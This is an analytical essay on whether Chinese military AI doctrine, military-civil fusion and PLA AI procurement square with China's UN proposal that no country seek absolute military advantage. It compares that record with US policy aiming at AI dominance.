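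So far, the United States and China have agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024, and both sides included it in their written summaries. It is a political commitment without verification, and it does not cover conventional weapons.

The next step is known mainly from officials' accounts. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording is broader than Bessent's but contains no specific commitment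 by either army.

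## Do Chinese military doctrine and military-civil fusion contradict the phrase?

China was planning to bring AI into its armed forces before its diplomats asked other countries for restraint. The State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that China would speed up the development of an "intelligent military". It also accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority" (*youshi*, also translated as "advantage") and said that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

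This use came more than two years before China asked all countries to refrain from seeking an absolute advantage. It supports reading the phrase as a charge against the United States, and it shows that Beijing saw its own build-up as catching up.

### Intelligentized warfare

"Intelligent warfare" is the official English translation of *zhinenghua*, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates more literally as "intelligentized". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says Chinese leaders describe it as the latest of three stages of modernisation. Mechanization brings in advanced machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* also counts hypersonics, nanotechnology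 and biotechnology as part of intelligentization, so Chinese texts about it are not always about AI.

The PLA started on the third stage before finishing the first two. In 2022 the report of the Communist Party's 20th Congress called on China to "study and grasp the characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare". The Pentagon's newest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), quotes this line and adds that the PLA is still working out the theory and doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds a more decisive turn in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. He says it treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. The two accounts are compatible, because the PLA could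 expect this form of war before working out how to fight it.

According to the Pentagon, the PLA's core operational concept is "multi-domain precision warfare", which uses AI to identify weak points in the way US forces find targets, communicate and give orders. The AI sorts through data from a single network of sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Commanders then concentrate their forces on the weak points, hoping to paralyse the opponent instead of wearing it down unit by unit.

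Chinese military writers go into more detail in articles from *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, that CNA summarised in December 2021. One predicts that AI will cut the time between observing something and acting on it to seconds, making "decision advantage" a key to victory. Machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans kept control of planning and final decisions. Another, by a National Defense University researcher, recommends using the strengths of the PLA's unmanned systems against the weaknesses of the enemy's. A third, on cognitive warfare, describes how to confuse an enemy by mixing true and false information, mislead its decisions and break the will of key people.

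These writers want an advantage over an enemy in war, as military planners everywhere do. Official targets are vaguer. The goal in the 2019 white paper is "world-class forces" by the middle of the century, which would require the PLA to be among the best but not ahead. In late 2020 the defence ministry more ambitiously spoke of "taking the initiative" in global military development. One of the PLA's goals for 2027 is "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, which the Pentagon explains as a way for a weaker side to offset a stronger side's advantages.

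None of this wording amounts to seeking absolute advantage. The Pentagon says that China wants to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation and "seeks to dominate" a range of emerging technologies, but those are American descriptions of Chinese aims. The PLA's military strategic guidelines, the documents most likely to settle the matter, are secret.

### How military-civil fusion works

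The PLA gets much of its AI from outside the traditional arms industry. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Under Xi the main purpose has been to bring civilian technology into the military, though the policy also covers transfers from the military to civilian industry.

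The Pentagon lists conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks as the main channels for military-civil fusion in AI. Procurement is another channel. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) describes a January 2024 study in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed how AI could direct weapons in automated "kill webs" that adjust as a sea battle changes. Six days after the study appeared, the military announced that the university had won a contract to build such a system. The university won fourteen public contracts for military AI in 2023 and 2024.

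Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to take part. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) write in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that military work can pay better than civilian work, and that registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation. Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in recent years, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou see no change in Beijing's goals. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, likewise judged that China was probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes.

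Military-civil fusion does not contradict the phrase about absolute advantage, which does not concern who makes the technology. It is a bigger problem for China's complaint about "technological hegemony". China wants other countries to lift barriers to technology for peaceful uses, but this policy makes it hard for a foreign government to know whether a civilian buyer will use it only for civilian purposes. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for defence work. This evidence makes American export controls harder to dismiss as mere exclusion, though it does not justify all of them.

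### What the PLA has tried to buy

The best public evidence comes from two studies by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the first, McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They checked a sample by hand, then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

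Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Together, the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. The most successful vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won twenty contracts, including one for a decision-support system.

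But the money still went mainly to the old state-owned arms companies, which won contracts worth $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. Their average contract was more than four times as large. Some of the new vendors may also have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that military-civil fusion caused the new companies' success.

The second study, by Probasco and colleagues, examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, focusing on sensing, command, communications, cyber operations and targeting. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise ships, track satellites or plan influence campaigns, and one described a library of faces, voices and scenes for making deepfakes in at least ten languages.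 Many projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments more than finished products.

They found an emphasis on countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space. This fits the Chinese account of a weaker army catching up, but it also shows why catching up can worry the stronger side. Many requests concerned the detection of submarines. The US submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. A network that could find them all would give China the kind of absolute advantage it accuses the United States of seeking through missile defence. Better software for recognising underwater sounds falls far short of such a network, but Beijing has not said at what point it would stop developing this capability.

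More recent evidence is weaker. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA was using commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, in cyber training, and had sought servers to run them for a command system. These details come from *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story that its publisher edited with AI, so they are best treated as a lead to verify.

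Contracts and requests show what an army wants, but not whether the product worked or reached a unit. The CSET studies exclude classified purchases, and the second found no requests for major weapons. The contracts with published prices totalled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The real programme could therefore be much larger or much less successful than these records suggest.

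### The case against China

Several critics contrast Chinese diplomacy with Chinese practice, but usually on related subjects. The research that Ellis cites and Mako's article both concern autonomous weapons. Probasco and colleagues contrast China's declared opposition to weapons in space with the PLA's requests for help in tracking and targeting satellites. CNAS's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) noted that the 2019 white paper criticised American "hegemonism" while urging the PLA to adapt to strategic competition, but it was published before China took its position on military AI to the UN.

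Applied to the UN wording, the argument would be that China contributes to the danger it gives as the reason for its rule, even if it never gets an absolute lead. China warns that pursuing military advantage through AI causes miscalculation and arms races, but its officers write about deciding faster than the enemy, and its army buys tools for blinding and paralysing the enemy's command. Such tools could push an opponent to strike first.

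This argument is strong, but it shows a conflict with the reasons for the rule, not with the rule itself. The rule covers only an *absolute* advantage and exempts legitimate defence.

### The Chinese reply

Beijing's official answer is in the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In its section on military AI, the government says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says that China advances its "military intelligence", which here means bringing AI into the armed forces, not spying.

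The sentence gives four grounds for doing so: global trends in military affairs, national security, the practical needs of defence, and the state of China's own military development. Summarising these as "for defence" leaves out global trends, the most awkward of the four. If China sets its pace partly by global trends, it is responding to what other armies build while they do the same, as in most arms races.

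China might answer as it does in the white paper's section on nuclear weapons, where the government says it does not race with anyone in spending, quantity or scale. By that standard, a country can improve its weapons quickly without racing, as long as it does not try to match a rival's totals. The standard works reasonably well for warheads but badly for AI, where quality matters more than numbers.

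In September 2026 Xie Hui, an assistant research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, gave a more combative reply on the state website China.com.cn. Xie was answering a Reuters report on Chinese preparations to use humanoid robots in war. Xie argued that a robot that can run and box becomes a military capability only after reliability testing, integration with other equipment and deployment. Reuters had found no evidence of armed humanoids in active Chinese units.

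Xie also accused Western critics of a double standard. The US Army is exploring military humanoids too, and American AI companies work with US security agencies, but Xie said people call this innovation when the United States does it and a threat when China does. Xie asked whether the critics were judging risk by how a technology is used or by who owns it.

The distinction between research and deployment is sound, and the CSET researchers make it themselves. But it doesn't fully answer the charge that China has broken its own rule. China asked countries to refrain from *seeking* absolute advantage, and a country can seek an advantage for years before it has a working weapon. Xie cites the 2021 position paper for its calls for prudence and for preventing an arms race, but does not mention its sentence on absolute advantage.

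### American aims

The complaint about double standards is stronger, because the US government openly says it wants to be ahead in AI. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan that July called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve American military pre-eminence. In January 2026 the Department of War issued a strategy for "military AI dominance". No comparable Chinese document is publicly known.

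American researchers sometimes assume the same view. Probasco and colleagues argue that the United States should keep its lead under the sea and in space because the PLA is trying to close the gaps there. This is sensible advice for an American government, but a Chinese reader could fairly ask why an American lead is normal and China's attempt to reduce it is a danger.

The Pentagon also wrote in the preface to its 2025 report, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." It said it wanted only to stop any country in the region from dominating the United States or its allies, by "being so strong that aggression is not even considered". Together with the AI documents, this means the United States wants to dominate the technology without dominating China. China draws a very similar distinction between strength and hegemony.

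China proposed a rule against seeking absolute advantage, while the United States has not endorsed one, so the American pursuit of dominance breaks no promise of that kind. American conduct can show that Beijing's critics are unfair, but it is not evidence that Beijing follows the rule it proposed.

### Hypocrisy, consistency or a common habit

The charge of hypocrisy is that China's leaders want the lead they condemn and use the UN to slow down the United States. China's secret strategic guidelines could prove this if they made a decisive lead in AI the goal, as could internal papers that described the diplomacy as a way to buy time. The nearest public hint is the journalist Jin Liang's argument against accepting limits while China is catching up. The charge would also become much more plausible if the PLA caught up with the US military and China then dropped the phrase.

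Another possibility is that China is consistent by its own definitions. It sees hegemony as a way of treating other states, it exempts defence, and it considers itself behind. The public evidence fits this explanation well, but that is partly because the definitions are so loose that almost any evidence would. The explanation would be much more convincing if China named an AI capability it will not build even if it can. The military AI section of the 2025 white paper does not name one.

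Another possible explanation is that China is behaving as major powers generally do, calling its own strength defensive and its rival's a threat. The Pentagon's preface and the similarity between Chinese and American military AI programmes support this. A proper test would also compare China with Russia, Britain, France and India, to see whether the gap between its statements and its purchases is unusually large. China could still be hypocritical even if other major powers do the same.

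On present evidence, consistency best explains China's wording, while the common habit best explains its behaviour. Hypocrisy is possible, but showing it would require evidence of what leaders privately intend, and contract notices provide very little. The case for consistency depends heavily on China being behind. The Chinese government said in 2019 that the PLA lagged far behind, but the US Department of Defense found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024.
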